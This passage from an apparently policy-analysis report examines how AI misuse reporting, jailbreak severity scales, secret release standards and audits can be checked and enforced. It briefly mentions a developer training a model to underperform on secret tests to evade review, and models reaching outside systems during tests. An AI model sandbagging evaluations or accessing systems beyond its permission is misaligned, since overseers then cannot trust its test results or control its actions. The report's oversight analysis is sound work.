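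| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | The Amazon report contained several flaws and one exploit; officials alleged much wider access without giving evidence | Probably low |
| Ease of weaponization | It works in one or two tries and needs little further effort | Anthropic called the flaws minor, but its account does not give the number of attempts or the skill required | Unknown |
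| Discoverability | The technique is well known and available online | Amazon reported it about two days after launch, but its researchers are specialists | Low to moderate |

On this evidence, the jailbreak does not look severe enough to justify withdrawing the model. But Anthropic is judging its own case, using its own tests and criteria it proposed after the dispute. Amazon, which found the jailbreak, is helping to write the scale, but it has a financial stake in Anthropic. Weaker models can match the results in Amazon's report, but the technique might still unlock something more dangerous, so an independent evaluator should try it on tasks that were not in the report.

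The proposal also does not specify how to combine the four scores. Suppose each runs from 1 to 5. One jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain, 3 for breadth, 5 for ease and 5 for discoverability. Another scores 5, 5, 2 and 2, in the same order. Adding the scores gives 14 for both, even though the first jailbreak gives attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere and the second could give a skilled group a powerful new weapon. A better rule would cap the overall severity whenever the capability gain is low.

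Capability gain also has a weakness, because it depends on what other companies have released. If a competitor launches an equally capable model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 becomes less severe on this scale, even though attackers can do just as much damage with it. This comparison makes sense when a government is deciding whether to withdraw one model, since attackers could switch to the other. But it is a poor basis for an industry standard, because every developer could excuse its weak safeguards by pointing to someone else's.

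The scale grades flaws that people have already found, so it is not yet a release standard. It could become part of one if developers agreed not to launch a model with a known, unfixed jailbreak above a certain severity. Anthropic described the scale as a work in progress that would change as partners responded. The company is also creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

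### How more open processes work

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI shows that governments can write detailed rules for frontier models in public. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, researchers and campaign groups, could comment. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed in July. Developers also had separate workshops with the drafters, which campaigners criticized as privileged access. But the drafts were public, so anyone could see which requirements had become weaker and question the changes.

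European standards bodies give companies a more formal role. The main ones, CEN and CENELEC, are private organizations whose members are national standards bodies. When the Commission asks for a standard to support a law, committees of experts write it and the national bodies vote on it. A company that follows an officially recognized standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. This gives the committees considerable power, and large companies can most easily afford to send experts to years of meetings. The process is also slow, and the committee working on the AI Act, which has concentrated on high-risk systems rather than frontier models, missed its original 2025 deadline.

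European standards have often been available only for a fee. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing a set of toy-safety standards, because recognized standards form part of EU law. The August framework has a different legal status because it is officially voluntary. But the court's reasoning is relevant if companies come to need the framework's approval in practice, because people should be able to read the rules that govern them.

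NIST usually publishes drafts, invites comments and revises them. It developed its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, released in 2023, this way, with contributions from more than 240 organizations. NIST has also had problems with a standard that the NSA helped to write. In 2006, it approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen the generator's constants could hold a secret key for predicting its output. They were able to find this weakness because the standard was public, but NIST did not withdraw the generator until 2014, after leaked documents had increased suspicion of the NSA.

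### Should developers write the rules?

Governments need developers' help to write release standards because developers know how their classifiers fail, what their investigators have seen users attempt, and which fixes would make a model useless for ordinary programming. Without that knowledge, officials might demand complete resistance to jailbreaks, which Anthropic thinks is probably impossible, or test for attacks that nobody uses.

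The same companies benefit if the rules are easy for them and hard for competitors. A requirement for high-security testing facilities might cost OpenAI little and be prohibitive for a start-up. A vague definition also favors companies that can call a senior official and ask what it means. Stan (2026) makes this case against the August framework, which few open-source developers previewed, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported a more practical worry that companies outside the briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it.

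The available evidence shows that large developers had better access, but it doesn't show that they got rules designed to hurt their competitors. They may have asked for changes that also helped smaller companies, such as shorter reviews. Publishing the draft alongside each company's edits would let outsiders judge whom the changes helped. Smaller developers and independent researchers should also be able to comment before officials finish the text.

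The Federation of American Scientists warns that the NSA director helps set the threshold for covered models and then decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It suggests adding assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. These centers could check classified tests without exposing them, but because the government funds them, they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

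### What should stay secret?

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. If a developer knew the exact tasks, it could train a model to do badly on them and avoid a review, or make its safeguards block those tasks and little else. A foreign government could also learn from published tests which hacking abilities American officials consider most dangerous. According to Mitchell, people who defend keeping the whole framework secret have cited national security and said that the document is still changing.

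These reasons do not justify hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works." The government could publish the general definition of a covered model, the criteria for trusted partners, the limits on employees' access, how long officials may keep a model and what happens if they find a problem. It could still classify the test questions, the exact threshold and any unpatched software flaws. If the rules change often, it could publish a dated draft.

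A commentator at Semafor offered a less suspicious explanation, that officials have little to hide because the rules barely exist yet. This fits the vague definitions that attendees described. If it is right, the standards Anthropic promised to help write are still mostly unwritten, and companies' suggestions could have more influence now than once the rules are settled.

A court may decide whether the public can see the text. Sam Hammond of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, arguing that final agency decisions are public records. The nonprofit Protect Democracy made its own request in August and sued four federal bodies on September 1, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It asked for a preliminary injunction and wants the government to disclose the framework,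 the legal authority behind it and the participating companies.

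## How can compliance be checked?

Even if a court orders the government to publish its framework, outsiders will need a way to tell whether developers follow it. The promise to report misuse is harder to check. If Anthropic sent the Commerce Department no reports for three months, an official waiting for them could not tell whether there had been no serious misuse, Anthropic had missed it, or its investigators had found it and told nobody.

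Different evidence would point to each explanation:

| Reason for the silence | The developer's case files | Simulated misuse by testers | Cases that outsiders find |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was no misuse | No confirmed cases | Staff catch and escalate most tests | Few or none involve the developer's models |
| The developer missed it | No confirmed cases | Most tests go unnoticed | The cases are missing from the developer's files |
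| The developer found it but did not report it | Confirmed cases with no matching report | Staff catch the tests but do not escalate them | The cases are in the files but not among the reports |

It is hard to believe that a company as large as Anthropic or OpenAI would go long without serious misuse, since both companies' threat reports describe one serious case after another. Useful checks therefore distinguish cases a developer failed to detect from cases it detected but did not report.

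### Matching case files with reports

An auditor can look for unreported cases by comparing the reports officials received with the cases the developer's investigators confirmed. The list of reports has to come from the officials, because a developer that hid a case could also claim to have reported it. Any confirmed case without a matching report needs an explanation.

This check works only if both sides use the same case numbers and the recipient keeps a log. There is no public evidence that the June promise provides for either. Anthropic could also have sent reports to several agencies, so an auditor who asked only the Commerce Department might treat cases properly reported to other agencies as missing.

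A developer could pass this check by rarely confirming cases, because a worrying case that an investigator closes as inconclusive never reaches the auditor's list. The auditor should therefore also read a random sample of dismissed cases. If a sample of 300 contains no mistakes, the true error rate among dismissed cases is probably below 1 percent, because at a rate of 1 percent the chance of such a sample would be about 5 percent (0.99 to the power of 300).

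That is good enough for cases that reached an investigator, but not for the many more flags that didn't. In the earlier example of a billion conversations, the second review dismissed about 990,000 harmless conversations and 90 malicious ones, so about one in 11,000 dismissed conversations was malicious. A sample of 300 dismissed conversations would almost certainly include no malicious ones.

The auditor would also have to read private conversations. If the government chose the auditor and told them what to look for, a court might treat the reading as a government search.

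### Simulated misuse

A developer's case files omit any misuse it failed to notice. To measure what it misses, authorized testers could open ordinary accounts and spend a few weeks posing as, say, an extortion group and attacking a closed network of invented companies. A few people at the developer would know about the exercise, but its reviewers and investigators would not. The agency that receives reports would also need to know, so that a report about the exercise did not lead to police arriving at a tester's home.

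Because the testers know what they did, they can see where cases get lost. Suppose they run 50 campaigns. The classifiers flag 35, reviewers confirm 28 of those, and the developer reports 21. The developer therefore reports 42 percent of the campaigns, and the largest loss is the 15 that the classifiers missed. The testers could also measure how long each step took and whether the reports named the right victims.

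Tests of this kind can reveal failures that ordinary records don't show. A count of weapons seized at airport checkpoints, for example, doesn't show how many the screeners missed. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

The test results would probably make the developer look better than it is, because testers imitate the misuse they know about and a foreign intelligence service would be more careful. The developer's staff might also learn to recognize the testers' accounts, for example from their payment details.

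Developers already let outsiders test what their models can do. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July review of nine AI companies, OpenAI reported giving testers a version with no safety filters and no training to refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind turned off the safeguards relevant to each tester's field and did not log what the testers typed. These are sensible ways to measure a model's abilities, but they can't show whether the company would notice a criminal using its model, because its detection tools are off or have nothing to examine.

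Testers who check compliance would also need more freedom to publish. OpenAI requires testers to get its approval before they publish pre-release findings, and it has the final say on what goes into its own safety documents. METR, an independent evaluation group, published a report after OpenAI's review and wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions. A regulator should receive the full results without needing the company's approval.

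### What Illinois's auditors will check

Illinois's SB 315 will require independent third parties to audit frontier developers every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

Audits of large developers start on January 1, 2028. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor must then report whether the developer has "substantially complied",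 describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

The auditor might not check incident reports. The audit covers "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which requires each developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, likewise describes the audit as covering the framework requirements.

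The auditor can check reporting indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a company promises in its framework to report within 72 hours, the auditor can check whether it did so, but a promise of an "appropriate response" leaves little to check. Another part of the act lets developers follow a federal law instead, but only if that law requires equivalent audits of "critical safety incident reporting". The legislators therefore seem to have believed that their own audit covered reporting, and they could remove the doubt by adding Section 15 to its scope.

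Even then, the auditor would be checking reports of critical safety incidents, a category that excludes most misuse. A company could therefore do very well in the audit without telling anyone that ransomware gangs were using its models.

The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. The ban on tying the fee to the result doesn't stop a company from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year. Federal legislators have circulated a draft, the Great American AI Act, which according to DLA Piper (2026) would have the federal government license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers. An auditor that could lose its license would have a reason not to be too lenient. Virginia has ordered officials to study a similar system, and the six companies in the Joint Commitment have voluntarily promised independent audits.

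Compulsory audits have had broad support in the Illinois legislature, where the bill requiring them passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that legislators had amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others about auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. They also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

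### Employees who know about an unreported case

An employee may know about a case that the company kept out of its files. California's SB 53 protects any employee who tells the authorities about a suspected violation of the act, including a failure to report a critical safety incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this also gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have reported an incident, so that nobody mistakenly reports a violation to the attorney general.

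"Covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, get wider protection. They are also protected when they warn of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The law, as reproduced by FindLaw, bars contracts that prevent such disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Employees who successfully sue over a violation can recover attorney's fees, according to the California Legislature's summary.

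Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes SB 53's definition of a covered employee as quite narrow. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that the definition probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court may have to decide. But SB 53 does not protect contractors, whom companies often use to look for weaknesses in models. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which would not deter one with revenue above $500 million, although an employee's lawsuit might.

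SB 53 would probably not protect an Anthropic investigator who revealed that the company had kept quiet about an ordinary hacking group. The attack would not count as a catastrophic risk because human criminals directed it, and the June promise is not part of the act. The investigator would have a better case if Anthropic had also made a materially false public statement about how it manages catastrophic risks. Otherwise, protection could depend on whether breaking the promise is illegal, because California's general whistleblower law covers violations of any law.

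Written protections do not guarantee that employees feel safe reporting problems. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies. Meta shared details of a reasonable policy, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The absence of whistleblowers is therefore weak evidence that a company is complying.

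### Published counts

The easiest way to check compliance is to compare totals. A developer could publish how many cases of each kind it confirmed and how many it reported, and the agency could publish how many reports it received from that developer, as NCMEC does for child-abuse reports. A mismatch would show that something had gone wrong.

A rise in the totals could still mean more misuse, better detection or looser counting, but even simple totals would be better than what the Frontier Model Forum provides. In February 2026 it announced that its members had "successfully shared" information under their agreement, without saying which companies had shared what.

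### Estimating the cases nobody reported

Victims, security firms and journalists find misuse too. An auditor can use their cases to estimate how many the developer failed to report, with a method that biologists use to count fish. The biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. For misuse, the formula is

N = n1 × n2 / m

where N is the total number of cases, n1 is the number the developer reported, n2 is the number outsiders found, and m is the number on both lists.

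Suppose the developer reports 60 cases of misuse, outsiders find 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The developer reported 12 of the outsiders' 40 cases, or 30 percent. If those 40 are typical, it reported about 30 percent of all cases, so the estimated total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. The two lists contain 88 different cases, which leaves about 112 on neither.

The calculation depends on the two lists being independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the other. Real lists would often break this assumption:

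| Situation | Actual total | Share the developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 200 | 30% |
| Both lists contain mostly conspicuous cases | 400 | 15% |
| The developer stopped 40 of its cases before outsiders could notice them | About 107 | 56% |

In all three situations, the developer reports 60 cases, outsiders find 40, and 12 appear in both groups. In the second situation, there are 100 conspicuous cases and 300 quiet ones. The developer reports 40 conspicuous cases and 20 quiet ones, while outsiders find 28 and 12. The expected overlap is 40 × 28 / 100 among the conspicuous cases and 20 × 12 / 300 among the quiet ones, or 12 in total. Because almost all of the overlap is conspicuous cases, the formula gives a total of 200 instead of 400 and makes the developer look twice as thorough as it is.

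In the third situation, by contrast, the simple estimate is too high, which is unfair to a developer that acts quickly. Outsiders could never have found the 40 cases that the developer stopped early, so the formula should apply only to the others. That gives 20 × 40 / 12, or about 67, and adding back the 40 brings the total to about 107.

For hacking, the first kind of bias is probably stronger, because developers and security firms exchange tips, developers warn victims who may then make their own reports, and everyone is more likely to notice a large operation. The simple estimate would then be closer to the most a developer could have reported than to the least. An auditor can reduce the bias by making separate estimates for conspicuous and inconspicuous cases, as long as each group has enough overlap.

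The small number of cases also makes the estimate uncertain. Even if the lists are independent, 12 matches out of 40 give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 18 to 45 percent for the true share. Matching errors can be just as serious. If six of the 12 matches were missed because of poor records, the estimated total would double to 400.

The outsiders' list would be the hardest to build. Victims rarely know which model an attacker used, so the auditor would have to compare server addresses and malicious files with the developer's records. Illinois will let members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, which could help with the rarest and most serious cases. The state must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

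The estimate does not distinguish cases the developer missed from cases it detected but did not report. An auditor can do this by checking the developer's files. In the example, outsiders found 28 cases that the developer had not reported. If an auditor finds seven of those in the files, the developer had detected 19 of the outsiders' 40 cases, or 48 percent, and reported 12 of those 19, or 63 percent. It missed the other 21 cases. Better detection would improve this developer's record more than stricter reporting would, though the seven cases it detected but did not report would be more embarrassing.

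### How companies kept earlier promises

The closest precedent for the June promises is a set of eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well 16 companies had kept them. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

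The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, and Apple came last at 13. A zero on an indicator meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, which does not show that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

This affects the security of model weights most. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and the average was 17 percent. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes average 17.) Some of those companies may have had good security and a good reason not to describe it. A study of misuse reporting that relied on public evidence would have the same problem, because a company that reported everything confidentially would look like one that reported nothing.

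Some high scores are just as hard to interpret. Companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images even if their models produced neither. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with NCMEC and another child-safety group, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also could not show whether the promises changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough and require companies to publish a progress report, for example after six months. The publicly known parts of the June 30 letter do neither.

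The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and includes incident reporting. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and survey answers collected up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. Incident reporting is one of ten indicators in the information sharing category and has no grade of its own. Another indicator in that category is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

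| Company | What the index found on telling governments | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A written process for serious incidents, with a named commander role and reports by the legal deadlines | B+ |
| OpenAI | No written requirement to notify an outside body | B- |
| Google DeepMind | An "aim" to share information about a model that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety | B- |
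| Meta | Summaries of risks from internal use, "as appropriate" | D+ |
| xAI | Nothing found | D |
| Mistral | Nothing found | D- |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | A duty under Chinese law to report illegal content and misuse | D |
| DeepSeek | The same duty under Chinese law | D- |

The entry for OpenAI is easy to misread because the survey question was about models that exceed a company's own "unacceptable-risk" threshold in safety testing, not about dangerous users. OpenAI already had a policy of notifying the police about some such users, and it had signed the EU code, which requires reports of serious incidents.

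In its previous edition, the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic has since published one, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU AI Act. This is modest evidence that a legal duty can produce a written procedure where voluntary promises had not.

But the index grades policies and publications and cannot show whether any company sent a report it should have sent. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume they are true. The index's evidence also predates Anthropic's June promises.

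### Attendance and substance in standard-setting

A company can join every working group on release standards and contribute almost nothing. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies they studied had joined an information-sharing forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by CAISI's predecessor. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, and that credit was based on agreements allowing officials to test their models rather than on records of the tests.

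Better evidence would come from what a developer delivered and what happened next:

| Evidence | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Which version officials tested, for how long and with which safeguards | Officials may have had access for weeks and run few tests |
| Test results delivered | Whether the developer shared bad results as well as good ones | The developer chooses which tests to run |
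| Computing time provided | How much help officials received, and when | The time may arrive too late to affect a release |
| Published comments | What the developer asked for, and whether the final text changed | Executives can make other requests by phone |
| Changes to a release | Whether a test led to a fix, a delay or tighter access | The developer may have planned the change anyway |

The version matters because a developer can alter a model after the tests. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and release, and that the model's summary document did not mention them. Small changes may be harmless, but outsiders need to know about them to judge whether the test results still apply.

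A change to a release is the strongest evidence, provided that dated records show the test result, the fix and a second test. Without those records, a change that follows a test may have had another cause. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 in June, but the export controls probably prompted that change, since by Anthropic's account CAISI rated the old safeguards highly too. A test that leads to no change can still be useful, because some models are ready for release. But if officials tested ten models in a row and no developer changed anything, it would be reasonable to question whether the tests served a purpose.

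### What outsiders can check now

While the August framework remains unpublished, the public cannot check whether developers and officials have followed it. For example, nobody outside the process can tell whether a company restricted its employees' access to a model as required, or whether officials kept the model longer than the rules allow.

Anthropic's June 30 commitments are easier to examine, but only in part. The company published a threat report in September, but the public cannot see whether officials received it in advance, as Anthropic had promised. Anthropic also promised the government a "significant" amount of computing power, which nobody can check without a number.

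Developers could fill some of these gaps without revealing any test questions. For each major release, they could publish when they gave the model to the government, which version they provided, how long the review lasted and whether they changed anything as a result. They could also publish the comments they submitted on the draft framework, unless they have agreed to keep them confidential.

The Commerce Department's inspector general, congressional committees and GAO can check more than the public can because they can ask for records the public cannot see. Any of them could start by asking Anthropic how many misuse reports it has sent since June 30, and then asking each agency how many it has received. Investigators could then look into any mismatch, though matching numbers would not rule out that Anthropic had missed or withheld cases.

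## What legal force does a commitment made under pressure have?

If investigators found a case that Anthropic had confirmed but not reported, they might well find that the company had broken no law. A court probably could not order Anthropic to keep its June promises, but the company has a strong reason to keep them because the Commerce Department could bring back the export controls.

### What kind of document is the June 30 letter?

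A contract with the US government requires an offer, an acceptance, an exchange of something valuable and an official with the authority to make the deal. Courts rarely treat a regulator's decision as part of a bargain, though the June 30 letter somewhat resembles one, since Anthropic agreed to do certain things and Lutnick withdrew the controls. In *D & N Bank v. United States* (2003), a bank argued that regulators had made a contract with it by approving a merger on favorable accounting terms. The Federal Circuit ruled that approval was not enough without other evidence that the government had meant to bind itself. The quoted passages of Lutnick's letter contain no such evidence, and they don't show that Anthropic signed anything.

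A license condition would have more force. The department can attach conditions to an export license, and an exporter that breaks one violates the export regulations. But Lutnick did not grant a license. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he wrote that "a license is no longer required" for either model.

The letter is therefore best understood as a record of Anthropic's commitments, which Lutnick gave as part of his reason for withdrawing the controls. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the department reserved the right to require licenses again if Anthropic fails to meet its obligations or if circumstances change. The department would have had that power anyway, so the reservation serves as a warning and creates no new legal right.

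One export regulation could make the record matter more. It treats certain statements to the department's export-control bureau as remaining in effect, so a company must tell the bureau in writing if its intentions change. If Anthropic's promises count as such statements, the company could not stop reporting misuse without telling the bureau. But the rule mainly concerns export documents and investigations and may not cover talks about withdrawing controls.

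The Commerce Department has secured enforceable commitments from a company before. In 2018 it cut the Chinese telecom company ZTE off from American technology for breaking an earlier settlement. To regain access, ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and agreed to host a compliance team chosen by the department for a period of ten years. The department also imposed a ten-year ban but suspended it, so that it could activate the ban if ZTE broke the new agreement. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic accepted terms like these.

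### The power behind the June 12 directive

Unlike the promises, the June 12 directive was a legal order. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The "unacceptable risk" of diversion that Reuters reported is also the test in a rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the bureau send this kind of private notice without a hearing. Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global reported.

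The act allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each willful violation. The department can impose a civil fine even for an innocent mistake, of roughly $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the department counted each foreign user as a separate violation, 1,000 users could cost a company $375 million. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had good reason to cut off everyone.

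These penalties apply to exporting without a required license. Lutnick has withdrawn the license requirement, so Anthropic would not face them for failing to report misuse.

Courts have little power to review such decisions. They can usually strike down an arbitrary agency decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted export controls from that review. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on an export blacklist, arguing that the department had clearly exceeded its powers. The D.C. Circuit decided that the company was unlikely to win. In 2025, the Supreme Court described that kind of claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass." Companies can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution.

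Anthropic had one promising argument that the department had exceeded its powers. Customers send Fable 5 questions over the internet and never receive the model itself. Older guidance from the bureau suggests that using software on a provider's computers is not an export of that software, and members of Congress introduced a bill in 2025 to extend the law to remote access. The government could have answered that the model's replies may contain controlled technology. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, which was sensible because a lawsuit could have lasted longer than either model stayed on the market.

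The threat of new controls is therefore much more serious than a fine, but it is poorly suited to enforcing a reporting promise. The department is unlikely to shut down a product worldwide because one report arrived two weeks late. It would also need to find a diversion risk, and failing to report an extortionist in Ohio would not obviously help Chinese military intelligence, although a court might never review the department's reasoning. The threat should deter Anthropic from openly refusing to cooperate, but probably not from reporting less than it could.

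### Other laws that could reach a broken promise

Some laws punish companies for saying one thing and doing another, even when the promise itself was voluntary.

| Law | Who can bring a case | Does it reach a promise to report misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, in some states, customers | Possibly, for promises Anthropic published |
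| California's SB 53 | California's attorney general | Only if the developer put the promise in its safety framework, or misled the public about catastrophic risk |
| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investors and, for crimes, the Justice Department | Indirectly, if the company misled investors |
| Government contracts | The agency, the Justice Department and whistleblowers | Only if a contract includes the promise |
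| False statements to officials | The Justice Department | It covers lies about misuse, but usually not silence |

The FTC can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It has often used this power against companies that broke privacy promises. It usually cannot fine a company for the first deception, but it can get an order and seek large penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order.

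A case about misuse reporting would be harder. Lutnick's letter was not a statement to consumers, so the FTC would have to rely on Anthropic's own post, in which "significant" and "appropriate" leave the company plenty of discretion. Many customers would not mind if Anthropic told the government less. It is also unclear whether the FTC would want the job. Duball noted that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with AI wrongdoing, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

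SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can seek fines if they don't. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. If Anthropic wrote its June promise into its framework, California could probably enforce it.

Companies write their own frameworks, and SB 53 lets them make material changes if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A law that punishes broken promises also encourages companies to make vaguer ones. A cautious lawyer, for example, would advise Anthropic to leave a promise about "any malicious activity" out of its framework.

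Private plaintiffs cannot enforce those provisions, but they can try to use SB 53 in other cases. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face breach that accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-crime law. The plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse the breach by saying its models acted autonomously.

Securities law may matter more to Anthropic, which has been preparing to sell shares to the public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. If the final offering documents said that Anthropic was keeping its commitments to the government when it was not, investors could sue without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The usual legal protection for companies' forecasts does not apply to an initial public offering.

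Investors would still have to show that the false statement was important. One unreported ransomware gang would probably not affect the share price, but a hidden failure that could bring back the export controls might, because the June controls made Anthropic withdraw its best models.

The False Claims Act could be the most powerful of these laws. A contractor violates it by knowingly seeking federal payment while hiding a breach that would have mattered to the government's decision to pay. The government can recover three times its losses, and a whistleblower who brings the case can receive up to 30 percent of the recovery. For the Act to apply, the reporting promise would have to be part of a contract, and no public contract is known to include it. An agency that buys Claude could ask for such a clause, which would give an Anthropic investigator who knew about unreported cases a legal route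 and a financial reason to disclose them.

It is also a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency about something that matters to its work. Anthropic could stop sending reports without breaking this law, because silence is usually not a false statement, but it could not legally tell the Commerce Department that it had found no misuse when its files showed otherwise. Lutnick could therefore make the promise much easier to enforce by asking Anthropic for a signed quarterly statement of how many cases it had confirmed and how many it had reported.

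These laws offer little help to the victim of an attack. A hospital hacked with Claude's help would have to sue under negligence law, which can hold someone who takes on a protective task liable for doing it carelessly. Courts usually ask whether the failure increased the danger or whether someone relied on the protection, and a hospital that had never heard of the June letter could not have relied on it.

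### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg proposed the pact and circulated the draft. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it.

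Most of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack systems in unintended ways.
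- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the fixes.

The published text does not mention reporting misuse to the government. Monitoring for cyber and biological threats could include watching for dangerous users, but under the pact the findings go to the company's own board. The clause about hacking concerns models that act on their own. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the clause followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

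The pact has no penalties, and it originally had no deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing." Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies already did some of what the pact covers or had promised to. But a public promise to hire an auditor is specific enough to check. The FTC or a state attorney general would have an easier case against a signatory that never hired one than against a developer that reported too little misuse.

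Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October it told the companies to report incidents and rogue behavior, and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This demand goes beyond the text of the pact, but its emphasis on rogue behavior suggests that officials were more concerned with malfunctions than with criminal users. The task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), so it would need another agency to punish a company that ignored it.

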